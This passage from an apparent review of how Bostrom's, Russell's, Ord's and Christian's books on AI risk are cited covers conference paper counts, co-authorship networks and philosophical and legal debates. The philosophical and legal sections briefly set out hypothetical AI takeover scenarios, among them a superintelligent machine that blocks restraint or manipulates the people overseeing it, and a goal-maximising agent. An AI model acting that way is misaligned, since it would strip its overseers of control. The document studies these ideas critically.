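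Both groups treated existential risk as the central ethical problem of AGI and took duties to future generations seriously. The technicians wanted technical experts to have more authority because they thought elected politicians were too short-sighted. The philosophers preferred democratic control and doubted that anyone is an expert on AGI, which does not exist. The technicians were also more sympathetic to deontology, the view that acting rightly means following rules or duties, although the researcher had expected them to prefer judging actions by their consequences.

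This suggests that the idea of danger from advanced AI had reached technical writers as well as philosophers, and that they disagreed about remedies. But the search found only papers that used terms such as "superintelligence" or "AGI", which many machine learning researchers never used, and papers were grouped by database, not by the author's training. The technicians' group includes papers co-written by Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors on the map of catastrophe research. Some of the agreement between the groups may therefore come from one small community that publishes in both databases.

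### Separate journals for ethics and technical safety

Before 2020, the journals that published work on AI ethics had little in common with those that published work on technical AI safety. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 and ranked the journals in each area by number of articles.

| Rank | AI ethics | Articles | Technical AI safety | Articles |
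|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *AI & Society* | 32 | *Expert Systems with Applications* | 249 |
| 2 | *Ethics and Information Technology* | 32 | *IEEE Access* | 237 |
| 3 | *Futures* | 17 | *Neurocomputing* | 200 |
| 4 | *Minds and Machines* | 16 | *Information Sciences* | 199 |
| 5 | *Philosophy & Technology* / *Science and Engineering Ethics* | 14 | *Applied Soft Computing* | 154 |

No journal appears in both lists. *AI & Society* and *Futures* are both in the ethics list, though they are in different clusters on the map of catastrophe research. Juric and colleagues did not rank journals for AI policy because it had so few papers.

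The technical numbers are much larger partly because the category is so broad. Juric and colleagues included fairness, privacy, resistance to manipulated inputs and, above all, explainability, the study of why a program gives the answer it does. Common keywords in their collection were decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), which have little to do with machines that resist correction. The topics closest to Bostrom's and Russell's work, such as whether people can safely interrupt a machine, had few papers. A researcher could publish in any of the five technical journals without having a reason to cite any of the four books.

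Of the documents they found, 47.7 per cent were conference papers, which the journal ranking leaves out. They also warn that much interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on advanced AI, had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons.

Database categories can also obscure the division between ethics and technical work. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) covers 6,084 articles from Web of Science, published between 2015 and 2025. The largest subject category was "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence", with 562 articles, which Qiu, Cheng and Huang take as evidence of the field's technical core. But Web of Science includes in that category *AI & Society*, which published 220 of the articles, and *Minds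 and Machines*, a journal for philosophers of mind and computing, which published 28. If both tallies cover the same articles, these two journals account for 44 per cent of the articles in the category.

Classifying citing works by journal is only as accurate as the database's label for each journal. Counting citations of *Superintelligence* by Web of Science category would assign many articles by philosophers and social scientists to computer science. The error would be largest in the journals where AI ethicists publish most.

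### Whom AI ethicists cite

Qiu and colleagues also ranked the authors whom these articles cite. They measured each author's *centrality* too, which is high when an author connects groups of authors who otherwise have few links. The top six were:

| Rank | Author | Citations | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Luciano Floridi | 479 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Anna Jobin | 337 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Nick Bostrom | 245 | 0.81 |
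| 4 | Yogesh Dwivedi | 237 | 0.15 |
| 5 | "Russell S" | 212 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Thilo Hagendorff | 206 | 0.51 |

Neither Ord nor Christian is in the top twenty, where the lowest count is 97.

Bostrom ranks third with 245 citations but could be fifth. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt has two entries, "Mittelstadt B" with 164 citations and "Mittelstadt Bd" with 97. Together they have 261, which would put him ahead of Bostrom unless enough articles cite him under both names. Qiu and colleagues also write that the European Commission's ethics guidelines have 256 citations, but their ranking omits the Commission.

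A bigger problem is that the text attributes authors' total citations to single works. It gives *Superintelligence* 245 citations, which is the table's total for everything by Bostrom, and it treats other authors the same way. Some of those 245 citations are surely for Bostrom's other work, such as the 2002 paper on existential risk or a chapter on the ethics of AI written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

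The entry for "Russell S" is even harder to interpret, because AI ethicists may be citing Russell and Norvig's textbook for a definition of AI. Russell first appears in the network in 2019, but *Human Compatible* only came out in October of that year. Articles published in 2019 can hardly have cited it often, so he probably first appeared because of citations to his other works.

Bostrom's centrality score of 0.81 is the highest in the top twenty and Russell's 0.02 is among the lowest, although the two have similar numbers of citations. AI ethicists who study medicine and those who study the philosophy of mind may both cite Bostrom even if they otherwise cite few of the same people. That would be consistent with people citing him for the general idea that AI could be dangerous, but it does not show that they discuss his argument. His score may also be high partly because he entered the network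 in 2015, before anyone else in the top twenty.

Qiu and colleagues also ranked individual documents, and they name none of the four books. The works they do name include Jobin's survey of AI ethics guidelines, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book about the harm that algorithms do. Citations of O'Neil's book rose sharply from 2020. AI ethicists evidently cite popular books that suit their subject, so popular writing alone can't explain why Christian's book is missing. The list is odd, however, because its most cited entry, "the general notion of artificial intelligence", is not a document.

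One heavily cited book can distort a comparison of disciplines, as a review of a narrower subject shows. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 works on whether robots and other artificial beings deserve moral consideration, and sorted them by the lead author's discipline. Philosophers and ethicists wrote 28 per cent of them, lawyers 17 per cent, and computer scientists and computer engineers 10 per cent. Excluding one book with 2,513 citations, the works had 5,992 citations on Google Scholar. Including that book raises philosophy's share of the citations from 35 to 54 per cent.

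Harris and Anthis list the outlier as "Bostrom 2014". This is almost certainly *Superintelligence*, since they cite it on the suffering of minds that a superintelligent machine might simulate, which the book discusses. So large a total would also be surprising for Bostrom's chapter with Yudkowsky, which appeared the same year. Harris and Anthis searched in August and September 2020, so the figure is probably a Google Scholar total with a known date, which has been hard to find for any of the four books. It is about four times the 611 citations on AcademicInfluence.com.

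The total also shows that much of the book's readership lies outside the research on catastrophe. Even if all 1,105 documents on the map by Jehn and colleagues cited *Superintelligence*, including those written after 2020, they would account for fewer than half of the 2,513 citations. Google Scholar counts theses and other material that OpenAlex may lack, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The review by Harris and Anthis can't show where the other citations came from, because it gives the disciplines of the *cited* authors.

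We found no co-citation ranking for AI law or AI governance that lists any of the four books. Lawyers wrote a sixth of the works on moral consideration, so they take part in related debates, but the rankings we found don't show whether they cite Bostrom or Russell there.

### Machine learning is mostly off these maps

The maps are useful for philosophy and ethics because scholars in those fields publish many journal articles, which the databases cover fairly well. They show which journals to search and that Bostrom is a standard reference in AI ethics. They are less reliable as evidence of influence because, as *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) points out, scholars may arrive at an idea on their own, then find and cite earlier publications. A philosopher who worked out the orthogonality thesis alone and later cited *Superintelligence* would look the same as one who had learned it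 from Bostrom.

Qiu and colleagues kept only records that Web of Science labels "Article", so a paper from the NeurIPS proceedings could enter their ranking only if it also had a journal version. Bareis and colleagues likewise limited their review to original articles. These choices explain why both studies contain little about machine learning researchers, so the gap is not evidence that those researchers ignore the books.

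Jehn and colleagues did not exclude conference papers, but their method would later remove many of them. A hypothetical paper might open by mentioning existential risk, cite *Superintelligence*, and then cite forty papers on training neural networks. It would match the search, but *Superintelligence* may be the only reference it shares with the rest of the collection, and a paper needs more than one shared reference to stay on the map. The rule would remove the paper even if it reported an experiment based on Bostrom's argument.

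Searching the conferences directly avoids this problem. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) reports a search for ethics-related keywords in 110,108 papers from AI and robotics conferences and journals. Use of these words was growing at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, but showed no clear trend at NeurIPS or ICML. The search covered words, not references, and was done before three of the four books came out. Searching the bibliographies of recent conference papers would show how many cite each book.

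## Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Until 2024, the main machine learning conferences accepted too few papers on AI safety for those papers to make any of the four books look widely cited. Any search of conference bibliographies for the books has to allow for this. Four citations of *Superintelligence* in 2019 would be very few among the thousands of papers the field published that year, but a lot for safety researchers, who had nine papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined.

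### From nine papers to almost a thousand

The figure of nine comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The categories were AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety category is for work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total.

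| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | All other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,643 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,950 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 |

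The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences themselves grew 4.4-fold, and the share of safety papers grew 25-fold.

A second count, in *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), found a similar pattern. It used two related DeepSeek models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), and their share jumped between 2023 and 2024, as it did in the LessWrong count. Both counts rely on models from one family and may share some mistakes, so Silva and Oduro repeated part of the work with Google's Gemma 4. DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on 98 per cent of decisions about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, but less reliably on whether that concern was central to the paper.

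Most of the growth is in subjects not closely related to the books' arguments. The largest subfields in the LessWrong count are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want (457). The next largest are adversarial robustness, or resistance to manipulated inputs (298), and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, 27 about the theory of goal-directed agents, and nine about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. These last three subjects are the closest to Bostrom's and make up 3 per cent of the safety papers. Alignment training is closer to Russell's, since much of it involves inferring what people want from their judgements.

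The two counts differ on the small subfields. The LessWrong count includes 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, while Silva and Oduro counted 11, although they covered more conferences. The total for a year is probably sound, but a count of papers about scheming is unreliable.

### Fewer papers from dedicated safety organisations

People at organisations devoted to AI safety seem more likely than others to have read Bostrom or Russell, so the LessWrong team also recorded whether each paper was connected to a safety group. They searched affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. Of about 2,300 safety papers with available text, around 600 had such a connection, including five of nine in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026.

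Based on rounded totals, about 450 of some 1,330 papers from 2019 to 2025 were connected, or about a third. In 2026 the share was 16 per cent. The post calls this a slight decline, which seems too mild. The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations, too few to explain the drop.

The number of papers without a known connection rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026. Their authors may have read the books too, but a doctoral student could just as easily have come to the subject through a popular method or a supervisor's grant.

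### The most citations safety papers could have given

A bibliography lists a book once, however often the text mentions it, so the number of safety papers in a year is the most citations any one book could have received from them. For *Superintelligence*, this maximum was nine in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in the incomplete count for 2026. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers in 2026, as it did in 2025, and 8.3 per cent of them are about safety, the maximum for 2026 will rise to roughly 1,440.

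The real numbers must be lower, since they would reach the maximum only if every safety paper cited the same book. Even the maximum is small compared with the early citation total for *Superintelligence*. The review by Harris and Anthis lists 2,513 citations by September 2020 for what is almost certainly that book. Safety papers from 2019 and 2020 could have supplied at most 35 of these, and fewer in practice, because NeurIPS 2020 took place in December. The LessWrong count does not cover earlier years, but allowing nine papers a year from 2015 to 2018 adds only 36. Safety papers at these conferences would then account for at most 71 citations, less than 3 per cent of the total.

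Coming out later barely reduced the number of safety papers that could cite the newer books. About 91 per cent of the papers date from 2024 or after, when all four books had been in print for years. Leaving out 2019 and 2020, when hardly anyone could have cited *The Alignment Problem*, lowers the number that could cite it only from 2,328 to 2,293. If safety papers cite Bostrom far more often than Christian, the six-year gap between the books would not explain the difference.

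Machine learning papers on other subjects can also cite the books, so the number of safety papers doesn't limit the field's total citations. A paper on language models might mention *Superintelligence* in its introduction, and one on biased hiring software might cite *The Alignment Problem*. In 2019, if one in every 300 of these other papers had cited the books, they would have matched the citations from safety papers even if every safety paper had cited them. In 2026, it would take one in eleven. A search of older proceedings should therefore cover every paper, since most citations may come from outside safety research. For recent years, a search limited to safety papers would miss fewer citations.

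AI ethics researchers at these conferences are a second group of likely readers of Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Silva and Oduro found 4,226 papers on AI ethics, about two-thirds of which appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing rather than at specialised ethics conferences. In 2025 those general conferences published 836 ethics papers and 1,255 safety papers, so counting only safety papers would leave out a large part of the book's potential audience.

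Earlier conferences published far fewer papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out, and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014. A book cited by one paper in a hundred in both years would have gone from 12 citations to 120 only because the number of papers grew.

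Conference papers are also only part of safety research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared safety research with AI ethics. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two specialised conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by 35 laboratories and other organisations and by individual researchers, leaving out blog posts. The maximum of nine for 2019 covers three conferences and would be higher if it included preprints and workshop papers.

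### Separate literatures before 2022

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the subject before the jump. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups publications by the citations between them. They searched it for terms such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "corrigibility" and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a sample of abstracts from each.

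The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, under 1 per cent of the 1.9 million in all AI clusters. About 6,200 were in clusters on robustness, 5,000 in clusters on interpretability and 4,000 in clusters on reward learning, in which a machine works out its objective from human behaviour or feedback. One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as photographs altered so slightly that people see no change but software misidentifies them. The LessWrong count includes only 66 safety papers for 2019 to 2021, so most research of this kind must be in another class there.

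Toner and Acharya found *Superintelligence* in a ninth cluster rather than in any of the other eight. They describe this cluster in an appendix because it was mostly not technical. It was a "grab bag" of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including philosophy, forecasts, public opinion and some technical safety research. They judged about 41 per cent of it relevant to safety. The most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book from 2005. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by AI researchers that turned general worries into technical problems, came second, and *Superintelligence* came third.

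The map comes closest to direct evidence of where Bostrom's book stood in the literature at the time. The book's citation links were strongest with general writing about the future of AI, including philosophy, and weaker with research on adversarial examples or neural networks. Technical researchers may still have cited *Superintelligence*, since one reference to it would not have moved a robustness paper into another cluster.

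Russell appeared in the technical clusters through an earlier work. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000, was among the three most cited works on reward learning. It introduced methods for inferring people's goals from their behavior, an idea that *Human Compatible* later presented to general readers. Toner and Acharya add that much of the research on reward learning was done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. A paper that develops a method Russell recommends may therefore not have been motivated by safety.

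### Safety research in AI as a whole

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of CSET, covers English-language AI research of every kind, including work published outside conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. Output grew by 312 per cent over the period, with an especially large rise in 2023.

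From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9 per cent. ETO's share of two per cent, which covers nearly the same years, is about twice as high. The 4.2 per cent in the LessWrong count covers a different period.

The main reason is probably ETO's broad definition of safety research, which covers work that aims to ensure AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes research on explainability, unwanted bias, and software that fails when real data differ from its training data. A study of why a car's camera misreads signs in fog would count, though it has nothing to do with superintelligence. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch is among the companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, with 93 in ETO's table, ten more than Nvidia.

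ETO's definition also ordinarily excludes theoretical and moral arguments about what fairness or ethics requires, and it is less likely to cover policy research or articles that mainly reframe a problem. An article defending Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might therefore not qualify. The 45,000 articles leave out some of the work most likely to cite the four books, and many of those included have no reason to cite them.

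The percentage also depends on the total amount of AI research, which includes a great deal of applied work. Nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of the total, were about AI in medicine. Safety's share also differs widely between countries. In the same years, American researchers contributed to 11,829 safety articles in ETO's data and 261,681 AI articles in its wider table, a share of 4.5 per cent. The Chinese figures are 6,772 and 459,932, or 1.5 per cent. ETO's tables give no world totals, but the shares they list for each country imply about 56,000 safety articles, roughly 3 per cent of all AI research. At the three conferences, the safety share was only 1.9 per cent over the same six years.

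These estimates also depend on a classifier. ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand, and the project then trained the classifier using keyword rules, each of which had to be right at least 74 per cent of the time. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

### Safety and ethics researchers as co-authors

Separate research communities could favour different books. AI ethics researchers may hear about Christian from colleagues, for example, while technical safety researchers may hear about Bostrom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies how separate these two communities are, but it uses co-authorship rather than citations, so its results don't show what either community reads.

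The initial dataset contained 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding NeurIPS and ICML for 2025. A paper passed the first filter if it matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, this filter caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but it also let through many unrelated ones. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the remaining papers by main topic, which reduced the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

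Keywords determined the final label. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and one that matched both as mixed (609). The rule is crude because the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could count as mixed for mentioning that it validated its results. Both lists also include transparency. Silva and Oduro found that their ethics class agreed closely with Roytburg and Miller's, but their safety class was narrower because it left out general work on robustness and explainability.

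To check the language model, two people each judged 120 of its decisions, and they agreed on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this high agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 0.925 is the raw agreement rate (111 divided by 120), and kappa corrects for agreement by chance.

Authors were labelled in the same way, based on all their papers together. The network links authors who wrote at least one paper together and excludes anyone with only one paper in the collection, leaving 4,564 authors. Its homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of their links would have been within a group.

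The figure of 83.1 per cent for links within a group seems to leave out mixed authors, who have matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent are with another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 per cent. For every 100 links between two safety authors, this implies 36 between the groups and 77 between two ethics authors, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, stay within a group. This calculation works only if it ignores mixed authors, and the same method reproduces the 71.2 per cent that Roytburg and Miller report for a network of papers. Specialists in safety and ethics do mostly write with others in their own group, but mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the regular authors in the network.

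Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics authors to find who connects the two groups. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. In their summary, they attribute the second result to 5 per cent of *papers*, but their table gives the figures for authors.

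Any network in which a few people have very many links will show some concentration of this kind, so the researchers compared the results with two null models, artificial networks that show what to expect if the division did not matter. One keeps every link and shuffles the labels, so a safety author may become an ethics author. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes which authors are linked.

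| Share of shortest chains | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but shuffling the labels hardly changes the concentration. The whole network depends on a few prolific authors to stay connected, and connections between safety and ethics depend on them only slightly more than connections between random groups would. The homophily figure, which neither null model could reproduce, is stronger evidence of separate communities.

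Another test measured the share of author pairs that a chain of up to five links could connect. The share was 16.9 per cent for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics authors were connected slightly less often, at 15.0 per cent, which suggests that AI ethics is itself a scattered field.

Safety and ethics specialists rarely write together, so it is risky to treat "machine learning researchers" as one readership for the four books. A citation count should separate safety papers from ethics papers, even when they come from the same conference. *The Alignment Problem* covers both subjects, so it would be a good test of whether the two groups cite the same book.

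### Other explanations for the growth

The four books don't explain why the number of safety papers rose from nine to 999 when it did. Safety's share of conference papers was still only 1.0 per cent in 2022, eight years after *Superintelligence* and two years after the books by Ord and Christian. It then rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to philosophers such as Bostrom, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the step that made it a technical subject. They may be right about where the ideas came from.

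Language models fit that timing much better. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts over 130,000 English-language articles about large language models from 2019 to 2024 and reports 886 per cent growth over that period. Once millions of people were using chatbots, companies needed to stop the chatbots from giving dangerous instructions, and researchers could easily test whether the companies had succeeded. Much of the work on red-teaming and alignment training would have been worth doing even if nobody had written a book about superintelligence. Silva and Oduro found that 37 per cent of safety abstracts do not mention any kind of harm.

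New funding is another possible cause. In the LessWrong count, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and only ten credit the next philanthropic funder. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, also bring people into the field. But dedicated funders and organisations cannot account for most of the increase, since 804 of the 954 2026 papers with available text have no known connection to them.

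These explanations do not rule out an influence from the books. Some people may have read Bostrom before deciding to fund safety research or founding the organisations behind five of the nine papers in 2019. A student who read *Superintelligence* in 2015 might not have published a safety paper until 2021. The books could also have prepared researchers to take up the subject once language models made it practical.

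Growth in citations would be just as ambiguous. If 5 per cent of safety papers cited *Superintelligence* every year, the expected number of citations from these papers would rise from less than one in 2019 to about 50 in 2026, although safety researchers had become no more interested in the book. Even if the rate had fallen to 1 per cent by 2026, there would be about ten citations, more than if all nine safety papers from 2019 had cited the book. Dividing the number of citations by the number of safety papers removes this effect.

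## What philosophers, lawyers, policy writers and social scientists cite the books for

Nine works from philosophy, law, policy and cultural criticism cite the books for widely varying purposes, which even an accurate citation count would not show. The sample is hand-picked. Nearly all nine works deal with superintelligence or existential risk, so their authors had obvious reasons to cite Bostrom, Russell or Ord and much less reason to cite Christian. The sample can show what kinds of use exist, but not how common each is.

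### Philosophers test the argument

Some of the closest reading concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use Bostrom's own definitions to argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI does not work. Their article appeared in the philosophy journal *Ratio*. They reduce the case to two premises and a conclusion:

- **Premise 1.** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
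- **Premise 2.** A machine's intelligence, however great, places no limit on what its goals might be.
- **Conclusion.** Such AI could therefore bring about an existential catastrophe.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each is read charitably, but they object that "intelligence" then means something different in each premise.

1. In premise 1, intelligence is general, since Bostrom's superintelligence outdoes people in virtually every domain.
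2. In premise 2, intelligence is instrumental, meaning skill at finding the means to a given end. Russell defines intelligence in much the same way in *Human Compatible*.
3. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, so both premises need the same meaning.
4. Suppose that both mean general intelligence. A machine that outthinks people in every domain should also outthink them about ethics. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so premise 2 now needs a new defence.
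5. Suppose instead that both mean instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody, because they consider only the moves on the board. Premise 1 now needs a new defence.

A defender could answer the last step by imagining a program that looks beyond the board and realises that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a young child can work out how to win and can also decide that it would be kinder to lose. It seems arbitrary to them to allow a machine the first kind of thought but not the second. They still expect that very capable AI without such reflection could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

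Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, since it could think about anything that people can. But it could consider a statement without being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so if killing everyone leaves its number of wins unchanged, the statement that killing everyone has negative utility is also false by the machine's standard.

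The same reasoning applies when a machine reflects on its goal. A machine built to maximise paperclips could consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce and normally keep its own. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the first one and destroy paperclips unless it switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so yields more paperclips.

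Häggström concedes that the reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes it act accordingly. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out, so he treats the matter as one of probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 30 per cent chance that the conditions hold and remove the risk, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if they fail, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent.

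Even this assumes that the true morality would favour human survival. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts nearly everything but leaves the Milky Way for people.

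Häggström's reply is convincing about the Go program, because Müller and Cannon never say what standard would lead it to take account of anything beyond Go. The reply is weaker on the larger question, because he assumes, as he admits, that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Both papers are about Bostrom's argument, so their references to it are essential. But citations within a single bibliography can differ greatly in importance. Häggström cites all four books. He defends the argument of *Superintelligence* at length, repeats a definition from *Human Compatible* that Müller and Cannon had quoted, and says his own estimate of the risk from AI this century is similar to Ord's 10 per cent. He mentions *The Alignment Problem* once, as a popular account of alignment research. A citation count would credit each book with one citation. Häggström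 also works in a department of mathematical sciences, so a count by author's department would classify his philosophical defence of Bostrom as mathematics.

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, do a different kind of work on the argument. In their chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, they observe that Bostrom and Russell each defend it at book length but never set it out explicitly. They therefore write out the premises themselves. In shortened form:

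1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence.
2. People may be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems are likely to pursue intermediate goals that are harmful to people, such as acquiring ever more resources.
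5. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

Both books supply material for this reconstruction. Bostrom's theses support lines 3 and 4. For line 2, Vold and Harris use a comparison with gorillas that Bostrom and Russell both make: the gorillas' fate now depends on people because people are more intelligent. They also take Russell's example of a machine told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people slowly suffocate.

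Vold and Harris also broaden Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom means an advantage large enough for world domination, but they also use the term for abilities far above the human level in some relevant domain. This makes the first line easier to accept and the second harder. For example, a chess program far exceeds human ability in chess, but anyone can unplug it. Vold and Harris partly allow for this by requiring that the domain be critical enough, such as military decisions, and that the system be able to act on the world.

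The conclusion is only that a dangerous system is possible. Vold and Harris say they do not aim to assign probabilities, yet they describe the risk as "(very) low". Ord puts it at one in ten. The five lines support neither judgement, so a reader who accepts them all would still need other evidence to decide how much to worry.

By 2026 the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the discipline's standard reference work, also covered the argument. Its entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* includes superintelligence and existential risk as one of ten main debates, alongside topics such as privacy, bias and responsibility. The entry lists *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* among the first books in a young field. It quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when summarising the argument and cites Russell when discussing how machines might recognise human values. It mentions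 Ord only in a remark that AI is one of several catastrophic risks.

The encyclopedia is not independent evidence, though, because Müller wrote the first version of the entry in 2020. A different philosopher might have given less space to Bostrom or less prominence to the objection by Müller and Cannon. According to the entry, some of the discussion of long-term risk is moving from superintelligence back to more general risks from AI. If that continues, philosophers may cite *Superintelligence* more for the history of the debate than for its current state.

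### A lawyer's footnotes

Only one of the nine works is from law. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) asks whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a legal person, able to hold rights and duties as a company can. He thinks most legal systems could do this, but that none has to and none should for now.

Chesterman considers two reasons for granting AI systems legal personality, the first of which is convenience. Companies have legal personality because it makes it simpler to own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Chesterman expects that extending it to AI systems would make it harder to settle who pays when they cause harm, though some lawyers hope it would make this easier. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Machines also don't need legal personality to do business, since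 the law already recognises contracts that software makes for its users.

The second reason is moral worth. Chesterman compares machines with animals, and notes that American courts refused to recognise two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as legal persons. He sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious, and thinks people who sympathise with a talking machine are projecting their own feelings onto it. For now, he advises strengthening the existing rules by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring companies to set money aside for possible harm.

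Chesterman relies here on court cases, theories of the company, and legal scholarship about robots and animals. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible* only in the next part of the chapter, which considers machines that exceed human abilities in every domain.

There the control problem does affect the legal reasoning. Licences, liability and penalties work only if the state can enforce them. A superintelligent machine might predict and block any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the people responsible for doing so. Lawyers would then have to ask whether human law could govern such a machine at all, and giving it duties on paper would not answer the question. Chesterman lists four possible responses:

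- reserve legal personality for people and their institutions;
- make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines;
- let machines act for people in limited areas, without rights of their own;
- agree international standards so that no country grants or refuses recognition alone.

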